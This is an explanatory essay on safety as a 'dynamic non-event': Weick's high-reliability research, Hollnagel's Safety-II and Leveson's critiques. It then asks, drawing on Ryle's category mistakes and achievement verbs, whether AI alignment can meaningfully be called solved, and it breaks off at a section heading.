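# Safety as a dynamic non-event, and whether AI alignment can be declared achieved

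## What does it mean to call safety a dynamic non-event?

A dynamic non-event is an outcome in which nothing bad happens because people keep adjusting what they do. It draws little attention because nothing happens. Karl Weick, an American organisational psychologist, introduced the phrase in 1987 to describe reliability in hazardous work, and safety researchers have used it widely since. On Weick's view, a clean record is weaker evidence that a dangerous technology is safe than it looks, because it doesn't show how much work went into preventing accidents or whether anyone is still doing that work.

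The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. An AI model is a program defined by its weights, the numbers learned in training. A deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, monitors and users, and the organisation that runs it. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers, users or society intend. These intentions can differ, so it matters whose a speaker has in mind. For example, a chatbot that does whatever its user wants may do things its developer never intended. An absence of incidents is a fact about a deployed system, since weights do nothing until somebody runs them.

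### What Weick wrote

The phrase comes from Weick's article "Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability", in the *California Management Review*. In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* (2008), the British psychologist James Reason quotes Weick as writing that "reliability is a dynamic non-event". Later writers have often replaced "reliability" with "safety". *HRO and RE*, a comparison of two schools of safety research by Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), discusses the phrase as a definition of safety and mentions only in passing that it was originally about reliability. *Safety Culture*, a glossary of safety terms, lists it under "Safety" and credits a 2001 book by Weick and his colleague Kathleen Sutcliffe. Weick also adopted the new word, and in 2013 he and Sutcliffe explained why "safety is a non-event".

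Reliability and safety are different. A car that never starts is safe but unreliable, and a factory can run for years without a stoppage while poisoning a river. Weick's claim was about keeping a demanding activity going without disaster. An organisation can often make itself safer by stopping work, but the ones he had in mind did not have that option, because the planes in the air had to land. Applied to safety, the phrase "dynamic non-event" keeps most of its meaning where a lapse in performance is more or less the same event as an accident, as on the deck of an aircraft carrier, but loses some of it elsewhere.

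Weick used "dynamic" to mean that "problems are momentarily under control due to compensating changes in components", in a passage quoted by Haavik and colleagues. According to the glossary, when one parameter of a system changes, others have to change to keep the outcome the same. Suppose a pump in a power station loses some of its output. The water level in the boiler starts to fall, so an operator speeds up a second pump, and the level recovers. The second pump now runs hotter, so somebody watches its bearings and puts off a job planned for that afternoon. At the end of the shift, the chart of the water level is nearly flat and looks much like the chart from a shift on which both pumps ran perfectly.

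That flat line is the non-event. Reason describes the paradox that accidents stand out but normality does not. SafetyRisk's *Can safety be defined as reliability* quotes Weick's complaint that people "see nothing when reliability is accomplished" and therefore assume that it is easier to achieve than it is. They ignore those who are best at it and give them little incentive to continue. The people who set budgets and staffing levels see the same flat line and can easily read it as a sign that the second operator was never needed. A similar loss of attention has also followed success in other fields.

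### A control room on a dull day

Weick described the work behind such a line in an interview with Diane Coutu, published as *Sense and Reliability* (2003). In the control room of a nuclear power plant, board operators, the people at the panels, watch for small departures from what they expect, such as an automatic system that does not respond as it should or an odd reading for some part of the plant. Either may be an early sign of a larger fault. Operators also notice when the procedure in front of them does not suit the situation, and switch to a different one. If an emergency signal means that they must shut down the plant's air supply, they check the whole system instead of trusting the blueprints, since someone may have added a valve or rerouted a pipe after the drawings were finished.

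None of this appears in the plant's output. Weick argued that operators keep a normal day dull by making judgements, adjustments and comparisons. He worried that an operator who decides the job is boring may stop making the small corrections. Serious failures in nuclear plants are very rare, so an operator who believes that a reactor is quiet by nature will have weeks or years of experience that seem to confirm it.

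Weick wrote this description of good practice as an admirer, and he did not say how many corrections a crew makes in a shift or how many of them prevent anything serious. The second number would be hard to find out, since nobody can rerun the shift without the corrections. The example shows what the mechanism would look like, but evidence that real organisations depend on it has to come from people who have observed them at work.

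### Organisations that could not learn by trial and error

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin started this observational project at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, and Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. According to Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* (2018), they were reacting to a series of catastrophes in which organisations seemed to be at fault, including the Union Carbide disaster at Bhopal in 1984.

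The sociologist Charles Perrow had just offered a bleak explanation of such events. He argued that some technologies are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees, and people close to the trouble need the freedom to deal with it. Some are tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance spreads quickly with no slack to absorb it, and these need central control. A technology with both features needs two incompatible kinds of management, so it will eventually have accidents whatever its managers do. The Berkeley group took this seriously. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) begins by acknowledging the general conclusion about such organisations, that "most will fail spectacularly at some point", and the group wanted to know why some had not.

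They studied the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. They came to call these high-reliability organisations, meaning that they do hazardous work under trying conditions with fewer accidents than one would expect. Unlike most organisations, these could not learn by trial and error because they feared, in the wording of criteria that Roberts takes from Rochlin, that "the first error will be the last trial". Nor could they easily make themselves safer by doing less, since the public expected a high level of service and would notice any decline almost at once. Instead, they trained continuously and had people check one another's work. On the carriers, a second crew member watched what the first was doing, and the crew had twenty different communication devices, from radios to sound-powered telephones.

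The group replied to Perrow that an organisation does not have to choose permanently between central and local control, because it can switch between them. In routine periods, decisions follow the hierarchy. When the tempo rises or something goes wrong, whoever knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank.

Of the three, the carriers best support the word "dynamic". *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), as extracted by Remembered Sky, describes a young and largely inexperienced crew, an officer corps that loses half its members each year, and a working environment that has to rebuild itself from scratch about every eighteen months. Electrical utilities and air traffic control relied on long training and stable teams. The carriers had much less of either but still performed very well. Some things carry over from one crew to the next, including the ship, the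 manuals and the Navy's schools, but people take their skill at working together on that deck with them when they leave, and their successors have to rebuild it.

Safety can also be lost quickly. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, cites the submarine *Greeneville*, which collided with a Japanese fishing boat. The sonar operator and a technician did not question what their commanding officer was doing, although their jobs required them to. The newsletter concludes that the crew went from high reliability to low "in a matter of hours". That may be right, but the conclusion was drawn after the collision, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a culture failed in one morning or had been weak for months and had been lucky.

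### Why so many responses are needed

Weick also explained this adjusting in his 1987 article. AHRQ PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a patient-safety library's abstract of the article, summarises it as a proposal to raise human complexity to match that of the system. The idea goes back to the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. Under this law, a regulator, meaning anything meant to hold an outcome steady, needs as many responses as there are disturbances.

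The law follows from counting outcomes in a table with a row for each of *d* disturbances, a column for each of *r* responses, and the resulting outcome in each cell. If a single response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, each outcome appears at most once in each column, and so at most *r* times in the table. A regulator can therefore produce the same outcome for at most *r* of the *d* disturbances, so even the best one is left with at least *d*/*r* different outcomes. With twelve disturbances and three responses, that is at least four outcomes. To hold the outcome at one value, the regulator needs twelve responses.

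The assumption that each disturbance needs its own response is a strong one. Real operators have some responses that work for many disturbances, such as shutting down a reactor, so a plant doesn't need a separate remedy for every fault. But where disturbances call for different responses, a team with few responses will leave some disturbances uncorrected. A new kind of disturbance adds a row to the table, so a team that had enough responses yesterday may lack one today, even though the team hasn't changed.

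Weick thought that the range of responses available to people affects what they notice as well as what they can do. In the interview with Coutu, he gave the example of paediatricians and radiologists in Boulder, Colorado, in the 1960s. By his account, these doctors would not consider that parents might be injuring their children, because the doctors did not know what they would do next. Once social workers who could offer protective services joined the teams, the doctors were able to see the abuse. This is an anecdote, and doctors' views may have changed in that decade for other reasons. If Weick was right, though, an organisation with few ways to respond to problems will also report few of them, and its record will look better than it should.

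### Five habits

The early Berkeley work was largely about structure, meaning who decides, who checks and how many channels there are. Weick, Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld shifted attention to habits of thought in "Organizing for High Reliability" (1999). Sutcliffe later told AHRQ PSNet that the article gave the field renewed energy when few management scholars were following it. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the article, describes five processes that make up what the three called collective mindfulness.

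The best known is preoccupation with failure. People treat any lapse or near miss as information about the health of the whole system, and they count complacency as a failure in itself. The University of Michigan Business School's *Managing the Unexpected* explains that success narrows perception and breeds overconfidence in current practice. This approach depends on people admitting their mistakes. Weick liked to tell the story of the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who sent a bottle of champagne to a man who admitted that he might have short-circuited a missile that went out of control. The man was right, and his admission avoided an expensive redesign. The 1999 article also cites Amy Edmondson's finding that better-led nursing units reported more errors than others, because their nurses felt able to speak. Few reported errors may therefore mean either that few occurred or that people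 didn't report them.

Reluctance to simplify means keeping several interpretations in mind. According to Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary adapted from Weick and Sutcliffe's 2001 book, staff at Diablo Canyon reminded themselves that they had not yet experienced or deduced every way the plant could fail. Sensitivity to operations means that managers keep their attention on where the work gets done. Weick's example was a commander at a forest fire who listens to the people fighting it.

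All three of these help people see trouble coming. The glossary *Safety Culture* separates them from two others that help once trouble has arrived. Commitment to resilience is the capacity to contain and recover from surprises, often by improvising. Deference to expertise means passing decisions to those who know most, which the Berkeley group had seen on the carriers. In 1999 it was called "underspecification of structures", and Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen (2015) still used that name in a study of a company that makes anti-virus software.

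### Varied activity, steady thinking

Reason thought that timely human adjustments keep imperfect systems going in an uncertain world, and that managers of hazardous systems partly undermine themselves when they respond to errors with more procedures and automation. Managers often respond this way, assuming that a reliable organisation does the same thing in the same way every time. Reason drew on the 1999 article for a better account of what stays constant. In a conventional efficient organisation, activity is stable but people's understanding of it varies, which tends to become apparent just before and after a serious accident. In a high-reliability organisation, the activity varies, but "there is stability in the cognitive processes that make sense of this activity".

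One of his cases comes from an operation on a newborn's heart. The scrub nurse counted the swabs, found one missing and said so several times. The surgeon, who had forgotten it in the cavity around the heart, carried on. After ten minutes the nurse announced that the operation would have to stop, because she would hand over no more instruments. The surgeon then had to look, and found the swab, which had been pressing on a coronary artery. The nurse's refusal was far outside the routine of an operating theatre, but she was enforcing the routine requirement that the swab count come out right.

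Reason also describes a case in which people adjusted and a patient died. An 18-year-old, largely recovered from leukaemia, was due to have one drug injected into the spine and another, vincristine, injected into a vein the following day. The hospital's rules required separate packages on separate days, but the patient often missed appointments, so someone tried to help by putting both drugs in one package. A registrar three days into the post, also trying to help, agreed to supervise, although supervising was not yet part of the job. A junior doctor injected both drugs into the spine, where vincristine usually does irreversible damage, and the patient died about three weeks later. Each of these departures from the rules was a local adjustment to keep the work moving, much like the operator's second pump, but no one was steadily checking what the adjustments added up to. Adjustment therefore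 does not by itself make a system safe, and an outsider who saw only that people were adapting could not tell the operating theatre from the cancer ward.

### How good is the evidence?

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that had avoided disaster, or should have. Roberts concedes that most work in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", which means picking cases by the result one hopes to explain. If all the successful organisations in a study cross-check their work, that does not show that cross-checking made them succeed. Researchers would also need to know how many organisations that had accidents cross-checked their work. In the early studies, the expectation behind the phrase "fewer accidents than one would expect" came more from theories such as Perrow's than from any measured rate.

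The researchers also studied their organisations at a single point, after many years of development, and knew little about how those organisations had reached it. Roberts illustrates the problem with an apocryphal story about the US Army. On the eve of the Second World War, an officer inspecting a gun crew noticed that one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody could say why. A veteran of the previous war explained that the man was holding the horses, though the crew no longer had any. Some of the practices the Berkeley group recorded on carriers and in control rooms may also have outlived their purpose.

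Peter Madsen and others, cited by Haavik and colleagues, observed that the early studies covered organisations with natural buffers against outside pressure, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and nuclear power plants. A navy can pay for a second person to watch the first, even in years when nothing happens. Public dread also helps. Paul Schulman and Emery Roe, in a chapter that Roberts summarises, name dread and regulation as critical influences on reliability that researchers have neglected. When people are frightened of a technology, it is harder to use a quiet year as a reason to cut the staff who kept it quiet. A company under commercial pressure, whose customers are not especially afraid, may copy the five habits but be unable to afford them for long.

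Madsen's group analysed a paediatric intensive care unit where something like this happened. Its leaders gave bedside nurses more authority to make decisions and trained them to use it. Deaths fell while the new arrangement lasted, and very few nurses left. But the leaders had to work hard to shield it from the rest of the hospital, and the unit eventually went back to its old ways. One unit is a small sample, and mortality can fall for other reasons. Still, this is closer to a test than a visit to a carrier is, because the habits were introduced at a known time in a place nobody had picked for its record. More such tests would settle a good deal, but there are few. A 2015 review that Haavik and colleagues cite found that research on high-reliability culture in health care had focused more on improving questionnaires than on trying changes and tracking the results.

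The case for Weick's mechanism is therefore stronger than the case for the five habits as a recipe. Operators, deck crews and nurses do make changes to offset disturbances, and much of that work is invisible in the results. How much it improves safety, and in what kinds of organisation, remains uncertain. Some absences of harm are also not dynamic. A house with no gas supply will not have a gas explosion from its own pipes, and nobody has to adjust anything to keep it that way. Weick and the Berkeley group studied work in which the hazard was always present and could not be removed by design, and their conclusions apply to work of that kind.

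In a 2012 reflection that Roberts quotes, Weick regretted that "high-reliability organisation" had become a marketing label, because people who see it as an honour already won will suppose that "you can move on to other things". If reliability consists of continual adjustment, or if, as Erik Hollnagel later said, safety is something a system does rather than something it has, then an organisation that moves on has begun to lose the reliability it was honoured for.

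## What did Hollnagel add by saying that safety is something a system does?

Weick described the adjustments behind a record without accidents. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, tried to explain why many systems need them. He belongs to resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how systems adjust to keep working under expected and unexpected conditions. According to his book *Safety-II in Practice* (2017), its researchers first met in October 2004 in Söderköping, Sweden. Two years later, Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited the collection *Resilience Engineering*.

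*From protection to resilience* (Hollnagel, 2008) credits that collection with the claim that "safety is something a system does, rather than something a system has". Aerossurance (2014), an aviation consultancy, illustrates the idea with an aircraft, which is not itself safe but which people may operate safely. A rested crew may fly it in clear weather one day and an exhausted crew may fly it into a storm the next, but an engineer who inspected only the aircraft would find no difference.

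### Why written procedures run out

Hollnagel's argument starts from what he calls safety by design, which means taking all practicable precautions before a system goes into use. Designers can rely on this only if they can describe the system in detail and predict how events in it will develop. Hollnagel calls a system tractable if it meets four conditions:

1. People know the principles by which it functions.
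2. A description of it does not contain too many details.
3. People can produce the description fairly quickly.
4. The system does not change while they are producing it.

He considers the fourth condition the most important, and in a way a synthesis of the others. A system that is obscure or full of detail takes a long time to describe, and the longer it takes, the more the system changes in the meantime. Suppose a hospital needs a year to document how its emergency department works, and the department changes its software, staffing or layout every six months. Some steps in the finished manual will be wrong and others will be missing, so the staff will have to work out for themselves what to do. Hollnagel calls such a system underspecified. Because its staff have to vary what they do to get the work done, he regards variation as "an asset rather than a threat".

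Writing more procedures may not help. Hollnagel (2017) pointed out in a keynote talk that about 75 clinical guidelines and policies apply to emergency surgery on one kind of broken hip. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) write in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care, that some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force. If staff consulted all of them all the time, they would have to stop treating patients.

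Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, edited the 2006 collection with Hollnagel but has become one of his sharpest critics. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) denies that engineered systems are intractable. She argues that engineers could not build cars and aircraft without understanding how they work, and that neither changes faster than people can describe it. Hollnagel gives emergency management after a natural disaster as an example of an intractable system. She replies that governments plan for disasters, and that without those plans rescuers would have no supplies or means of communication. She adds that if a dangerous system were too intractable for its own designers to understand, an operator would have little chance of understanding it in the middle of an emergency.

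This is a serious difficulty, because Hollnagel's answer to intractability relies on the same people whom intractability handicaps. An operator can notice a falling water level and correct it without a full description of the plant, which partly answers the objection. But to know whether the correction will cause trouble elsewhere, the operator needs to understand more than the water level. Leveson also concedes, in the same paper, that complex systems now have too many possible states for anyone to test them all, and that engineers are building systems whose unintended behaviour they "cannot anticipate or guard against". She and Hollnagel therefore agree that designers' knowledge is incomplete, but disagree about how much safety designers can achieve despite that.

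Tractability can also change. Haavik and colleagues explain that Hollnagel uses the word for how well an organisation understands a system, whereas Perrow's "complexity" refers to how the system is built. A better method of analysis could therefore make a system more tractable without changing any of its parts.

### Constraint and adjustment

In the 2008 paper Hollnagel set out two idealised explanations of why systems are safe. According to Theory W, a system is safe because it is well designed and scrupulously maintained, its procedures are complete and correct, its operators behave as they were trained to, and its designers foresaw every contingency. On this view, any variation in how people work is a threat that managers should constrain with barriers, interlocks, rules or automation. According to Theory Z, a system is safe because people learn to work around its design flaws, adjust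 to the situation's demands, interpret procedures to suit the conditions, and notice and often correct things that go wrong.

According to Theory Z, the variation that makes work succeed sometimes also combines to cause an accident, so managers cannot eliminate accidents by eliminating variation. Hollnagel advises them to monitor the system continuously, reduce variation that threatens to get out of control and encourage variation that helps. The fatal injection of vincristine fits this account well, because nobody was watching how several helpful adjustments combined.

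Leveson doubts that anybody believes Theory W. Hollnagel repeated much of it in a 2014 book, where he wrote that the usual practice of accident analysis and risk assessment assumes that designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. Leveson replies that in forty years she has never met an engineer who thought so. Anyone who did would put the risk at zero and have no reason to assess it. Theory W is therefore unfair as a description of engineers, but it is still useful as a list of what would have to be true for constraint to be enough by itself.

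Constraint is sometimes the better remedy. In *Safety-III*, a later paper on health care, Leveson gives the example of the tubes that carry drugs, oxygen and nutrition to a patient. If each kind of tube has its own connector, nobody can join the wrong two, however tired they are. Policies and training would make the mistake rarer but would probably not eliminate it. The special connectors cost more than universal ones, but once installed they protect patients without relying on anyone's judgement.

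Hollnagel's argument leaves room for safety properties that designers settle in advance, such as the shape of a connector. For the hardware in a system, he calls safety by design "not only an option but a requirement", and he concludes that management must complement it. He writes that a machine's performance can stay almost constant until it fails, whereas people tire, lose concentration and respond to what their colleagues expect. He is less careful elsewhere in the same paper, where he writes that "safety cannot be managed by constraints". Leveson complains that he spends 200 pages of the 2014 book attacking successful practices and then recommends keeping them.

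### Four abilities

Hollnagel also described what an organisation needs to manage safety in this way. It must be able to respond to disturbances, and its staff must be able to adapt prepared responses because real situations often differ from the expected ones. It must monitor what is happening, including its own performance, and reconsider from time to time whether it is watching the right things. It must anticipate disruptions and pressures beyond the near future. It must also learn from experience, which involves deciding which events to learn from, when to do so and what to change as a result.

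He later turned these four abilities into a set of questions, the Resilience Assessment Grid. One department's version covers whether staff prepare and practise action plans for a list of everyday and unexpected events, whether they revise the list systematically, and whether they follow defined thresholds for changing how they work when patients are sicker or there are more of them. Unlike a count of injuries, the grid lets managers assess a department before anyone has been hurt. Its weakness is that a department may have a plan for every event on the list and still carry the plans out badly.

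The four abilities also show that "does, rather than has" is slightly too simple. An ability is something an organisation has, and Hollnagel writes that an organisation "must have" these four. A fire brigade still has the ability to put out fires on a night when there are none, but it will gradually lose that ability if it stops training, replacing its equipment and recruiting.

### One failure in ten thousand

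Hollnagel's best-known terms name two definitions of safety. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Under Safety-II, it is safe when as many things as possible go right, and safety is the ability to succeed under varying conditions. In the white paper, Hollnagel and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an activity that fails once in 10,000 attempts. Regulators require reports on the one failure, investigators look for its causes, and researchers discuss it at conferences. Hardly anyone studies the 9,999 successes, although explaining the failure ought to begin with how the work normally succeeds.

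They also point out that if safety is the absence of accidents, a perfectly safe system leaves nothing to measure. Managers will then find it very hard to show that their safety programme worked, and therefore hard to defend its budget. If no accident happens, money spent on safety seems wasted, and managers who spent nothing seem to have saved wisely.

A manager cannot tell with any confidence from one year without failures whether standards have slipped. Suppose a hospital carries out 1,000 procedures a year, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of failure. It will have no failures in about nine years out of ten. If standards slipped until failure was ten times as likely, it would still have none in more than a third of years.

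Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I reactive because it responds to accidents and to risks that somebody has judged unacceptable. Leveson objects that people who deal with a risk before it causes an accident are not reacting to anything. She writes that engineers have tried to anticipate hazards for at least a century, and that hospitals do not wait for an infection before they sterilise their instruments. She is right, and the label "reactive" should be dropped, but the observation about the neglected 9,999 doesn't depend on it.

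### Can anyone count a non-event?

Hollnagel recast Weick's non-event as an event that people can observe. In 2006 his view was close to Weick's, and he wrote in *Resilience Engineering* that "safety is the sum of the accidents that do not occur". By 2014 he was dissatisfied with that view. Haavik and colleagues quote him as calling Weick's definition "very clever" but objecting that nobody can easily count, or even notice, something that has not happened. He proposed calling safety a dynamic event instead, meaning an activity that goes well, which people can count if they make the effort. He argued in *Is safety a subject for science?* that researchers should therefore study situations in which nothing goes wrong.

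In his 2017 talk, Hollnagel expressed the new definition as a sum of acceptable outcomes and said that the more of them there are, the safer the system is. This does not work as a measure. If every procedure either succeeds or fails, the number of successes adds nothing to what we know from the total and the number of failures. The sum can also rank a more dangerous system as safer. Suppose one hospital carries out 10,000 procedures with one failure, and another carries out 20,000 with 100 failures. The second has more acceptable outcomes (19,900 compared with 9,999), but its patients are fifty times as likely to suffer a failure.

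Haavik and colleagues point out that in Weick's phrase, "dynamic" describes the work and "non-event" describes its result. They think Hollnagel's rewording is little more than wordplay, but that it draws researchers' attention to the work. An observer in a control room cannot see the accident that didn't happen, but can see an operator speed up the second pump and ask why. Such observation can establish that people are still making adjustments, but not how many accidents those adjustments prevent.

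### When everything goes right and people are hurt

Leveson's most important objection is that Safety-II confuses safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it keeps performing its specified function. She defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. A person can safely fire a reliable gun in an empty desert by pointing it away from themselves. Firing the same gun in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe, even though the gun is just as reliable there.

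Her engineering examples have the same structure. A navigation unit operated safely on the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it on the Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory, and it contributed to the loss of that rocket on its first launch. At Warsaw, the crew of an Airbus A320 landed in a storm and tried to slow the aircraft with reverse thrust. Reverse thrust is dangerous in flight, so the designers had written software to block it until certain conditions showed that the aircraft was on the ground. Those conditions were not met in that weather, so the software blocked the crew's command, and the aircraft hit a mound at the end of the runway even though no component had failed.

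If reliable parts can produce an accident, having more things "go right" does not necessarily make anyone safer. Hollnagel and colleagues suggest that Safety-II resolves the possible conflict between safety and productivity because both consist of work going well, but defining them the same way does not remove the conflict. According to Leveson, doctors and nurses in American outpatient surgery often skip safety checks that slow the work down. Someone who judged the work by the number of completed operations would count days with skipped checks as good ones.

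When staff leave out a step and nothing bad happens, they can also wrongly conclude that the step was unnecessary. Operators had used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. Leveson adopts the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's idea that people seeking efficiency drift towards the limit of safe working, and usually discover where it is by crossing it. Hollnagel and colleagues partly address this problem in the white paper. They tell managers to remain sensitive to the possibility of failure, and they trace many accidents to short cuts that pile up without adequate supervision. But when nothing goes wrong, a dangerous short cut can look just like a skilful adjustment. To tell them apart, somebody has to analyse what could go wrong, which is what safety engineers already do.

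Leveson is particularly puzzled by Hollnagel's claim that things go right and go wrong "in the same way", but one of her own cases helps to explain it. A nurse did not give a patient a certain drug before an operation, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had always omitted the drug before similar operations, and no harm had followed. This operation was new to the hospital and did require the drug, but nobody had told the nurse, and the doctor didn't mention it when handing over the patient. The nurse did what had always worked, but the situation had changed, which is very much what Hollnagel has in mind. Leveson recommends design changes to the handover, the electronic records and the assignment of responsibility, and these are compatible with Hollnagel's diagnosis.

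### Does Safety-II reduce harm?

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, groups Safety-II with two related movements and describes their main tenets as untested propositions. Cooper found no published, peer-reviewed evidence that the movements reduce injuries or otherwise improve safety, although regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand had adopted them. Cooper also argues that supporters return to traditional methods when they have to solve an actual safety problem.

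Hollnagel might not disagree with the last point. In a 2012 text that Cooper quotes, he and a co-author described Safety-II as a new perspective rather than a new practice. The white paper also presents Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary and recommends keeping many existing methods. But if Safety-II is only a perspective, its supporters cannot promise fewer injuries, and Cooper is entitled to ask for a test if they do.

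Such a test would be difficult in aviation because accidents are rare. Failures are common enough to test for in hospitals, where Hollnagel and colleagues put the rate at between a few per cent and 10 per cent. At a rate of 5 per cent, two groups of about 1,000 patients each would usually be enough to detect a halving of that rate, if researchers could assign the new approach to one group and keep it away from the other. According to an article on Hollnagel's influence, summarised by the University of Oxford, his ideas have helped health-care teams to investigate incidents and to see how everyday adaptations both sustain and threaten safety. This is evidence that people find the ideas useful, but it doesn't show that patients come to less harm.

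Cooper's evidence supports the conclusion that Safety-II's benefits have not been shown, but not the title's suggestion that there is nothing to it. Leveson's programme faces a similar difficulty. She attributes aviation's very low accident rates to system safety engineering, and aviation's record is far better than any record credited to Safety-II. But aviation changed its aircraft, training, regulation and reporting over the same decades, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much each change contributed.

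### A property of the whole

Cooper quotes Hollnagel and Woods as writing in 2006 that "safety is not a system property", while Leveson writes that it is. They disagree less than this suggests, because Leveson calls safety an emergent property, one that arises from how a system's parts interact with each other and their surroundings. Nobody can find it by inspecting one part. She would therefore agree that an aircraft is not safe by itself.

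Leveson and Hollnagel differ more over what design can do. Leveson holds that design determines whether people can adjust at all. Operators need to know that something has gone wrong, get accurate information in time to use it, and have some means of intervening. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. The operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but they had lost their instruments and much of their ability to control the plant. Better placed equipment would have let them use their skill. This is a gap in Hollnagel's account, which covers the people who adjust much more than the machinery that lets them.

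Rules can help people adjust too. Pedersen, in *Standardisation or resilience*, criticises the habit of treating rules and flexibility as opposites in patient safety. For example, the scrub nurse who stopped the heart operation could defy the surgeon with confidence because she had a fixed rule to support her.

Leveson's view is close to Hollnagel's in that she thinks the work continues after the design is finished. She writes that people must also operate systems safely, and that somebody must keep checking whether the designers' assumptions still hold as the system and its surroundings change. Designers can settle some things in advance, such as which tubes fit together, but whether a hospital is safe this year also depends on what its staff are doing now and whether anyone has noticed what has changed. Of these cases, the Ariane navigation unit is the closest to an AI model with fixed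 weights, because keeping the unit exactly as it was did not keep it safe on a different rocket.

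## Is it a category error to say that alignment is solved?

An AI model stays the same while people find new uses for it, just as the Ariane unit stayed the same while the rocket around it changed. Some writers conclude from such changes that "alignment is solved" could never be true, however good the engineering, because alignment is not the sort of thing that can be solved. On their view, the claim is a category error, which means it treats something as belonging to the wrong logical type.

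*Non-termination*, an essay on an AI safety forum, explicitly calls it a category error to say that alignment is solved. It argues that AI risk is a permanent condition that people have to manage, and that safeguards will decay if their designers think of them as final. Other critics compare alignment to a good marriage or peace between states, which people have to maintain and no paper could solve.

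This is a more serious charge than falsehood. If "alignment is solved" is merely false, a few more years of research may make it true. If it is a category error, research won't help. Which of these it is depends on what the speaker means, and people who use the sentence can mean at least five things:

1. No AI disaster will happen.
2. This model has a stated property, for example that it never hides a mistake from its user.
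3. Developers have a method that reliably gives models that property.
4. The institutions around AI can detect failures and correct them.
5. No more work is needed.

Any of these can be true without the others. A developer may produce one well-behaved model by luck and not know how to produce another. A reliable method will not prevent a disaster if a careless rival ignores it. Institutions that correct failures matter most when models do not reliably have the property.

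### What Ryle meant by a category mistake

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes*, the label "category mistake" seems to appear first in the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, the libraries and the museum, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way everything the visitor has already seen is organised, rather than one more building. In another example, a foreigner at a cricket match sees who bowls, who bats and who keeps wicket, and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit.

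Someone could make the same mistake about a deployed AI system by inspecting the model, the monitors and the staff, and then asking which of them contains the safety. Leveson would answer that safety arises from how they interact. But that mistake is about where safety is found, and a claim about alignment does not necessarily contain the same mistake.

Category mistakes, such as "The number two is blue", are odd in a way that simply false sentences, such as "2 + 2 = 5", are not (Magidor, *Category Mistakes*, 2025). One rough test is to add a "not". "The number two is not blue" is still nearly as odd, whereas "2 + 2 is not 5" is sensible. "Alignment is not solved" is sensible too. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used it as the title of a 2026 essay and gave evidence for it.

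The test isn't conclusive, because Ryle cared most about mistakes that sound fine. He described a student of politics who understands the Home Office and the Church of England well but struggles to explain how they are connected with the British Constitution, because he thinks of the Constitution as one more institution. In his introduction, Ryle defined a concept's logical type as the set of ways in which people can legitimately use it, and he tried to expose wrong uses by showing that they lead to absurd conclusions. Anyone who accuses alignment researchers of a category error therefore has to show that the researchers' use of the concept leads to an absurd conclusion.

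*Non-termination* instead makes predictions. If its view is right, alignment methods will keep needing revision, oversight will gradually become a formality, and the problem will never feel solved for good. It concedes that evidence of durable, self-maintaining alignment mechanisms would weaken its view. That concession is to its credit, but it makes the argument empirical, whereas no observation could weaken the case that "The number two is blue" is a category error. The essay's forecast that the upkeep will never end may well be right, but it is a claim about the world rather than about logic.

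### Getting and keeping

Ryle also drew a more helpful distinction, between verbs that describe tasks and verbs that describe achievements. Treating a patient is a task, and curing the patient is an achievement. Searching and finding are related in the same way, as are running and winning. An achievement verb adds that something is true beyond the effort itself. For a runner to win, the rivals must also reach the tape later. People can therefore do everything well and still fail, or succeed by luck, as when a random jolt repairs a clock.

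Ryle counted "solve" among the achievement verbs. One sign of an achievement verb is that adverbs of effort do not fit it. For example, a doctor can treat a patient assiduously but cannot cure one assiduously. "We are working on alignment" describes a task, and no amount of that work is enough by itself to make "we have solved alignment" true. Ryle pointed out that a runner can claim to have won a race he lost, and someone who claims to have solved alignment likewise has to withdraw the claim if it turns out to be false.

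Many achievements happen at a moment, such as finding a thimble or checkmating an opponent, but others last. Ryle's examples of the lasting kind are keeping a secret, holding an enemy at bay and staying in the lead. A person who has kept a secret for ten years can truthfully claim an achievement, but still has to keep the secret for as long as it matters. An outsider sees nothing happen in those ten years and cannot tell how often the person had to change the subject to protect the secret. Weick's dynamic non-event is an achievement of this lasting kind.

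Solving a problem is something done once, like finding a thimble, whereas a deployed system's good behaviour has to be maintained, like keeping a secret. The critics have probably noticed this mismatch. But it can still make sense to call alignment solved, because people can solve the problem of how to maintain something. Cryptographers, for example, have worked out how to keep a message secret on a line that anyone can tap. Their users still have to guard their keys every day, but nobody thinks this makes it a confusion to say that the cryptographers solved the problem.

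### How close did people think they were?

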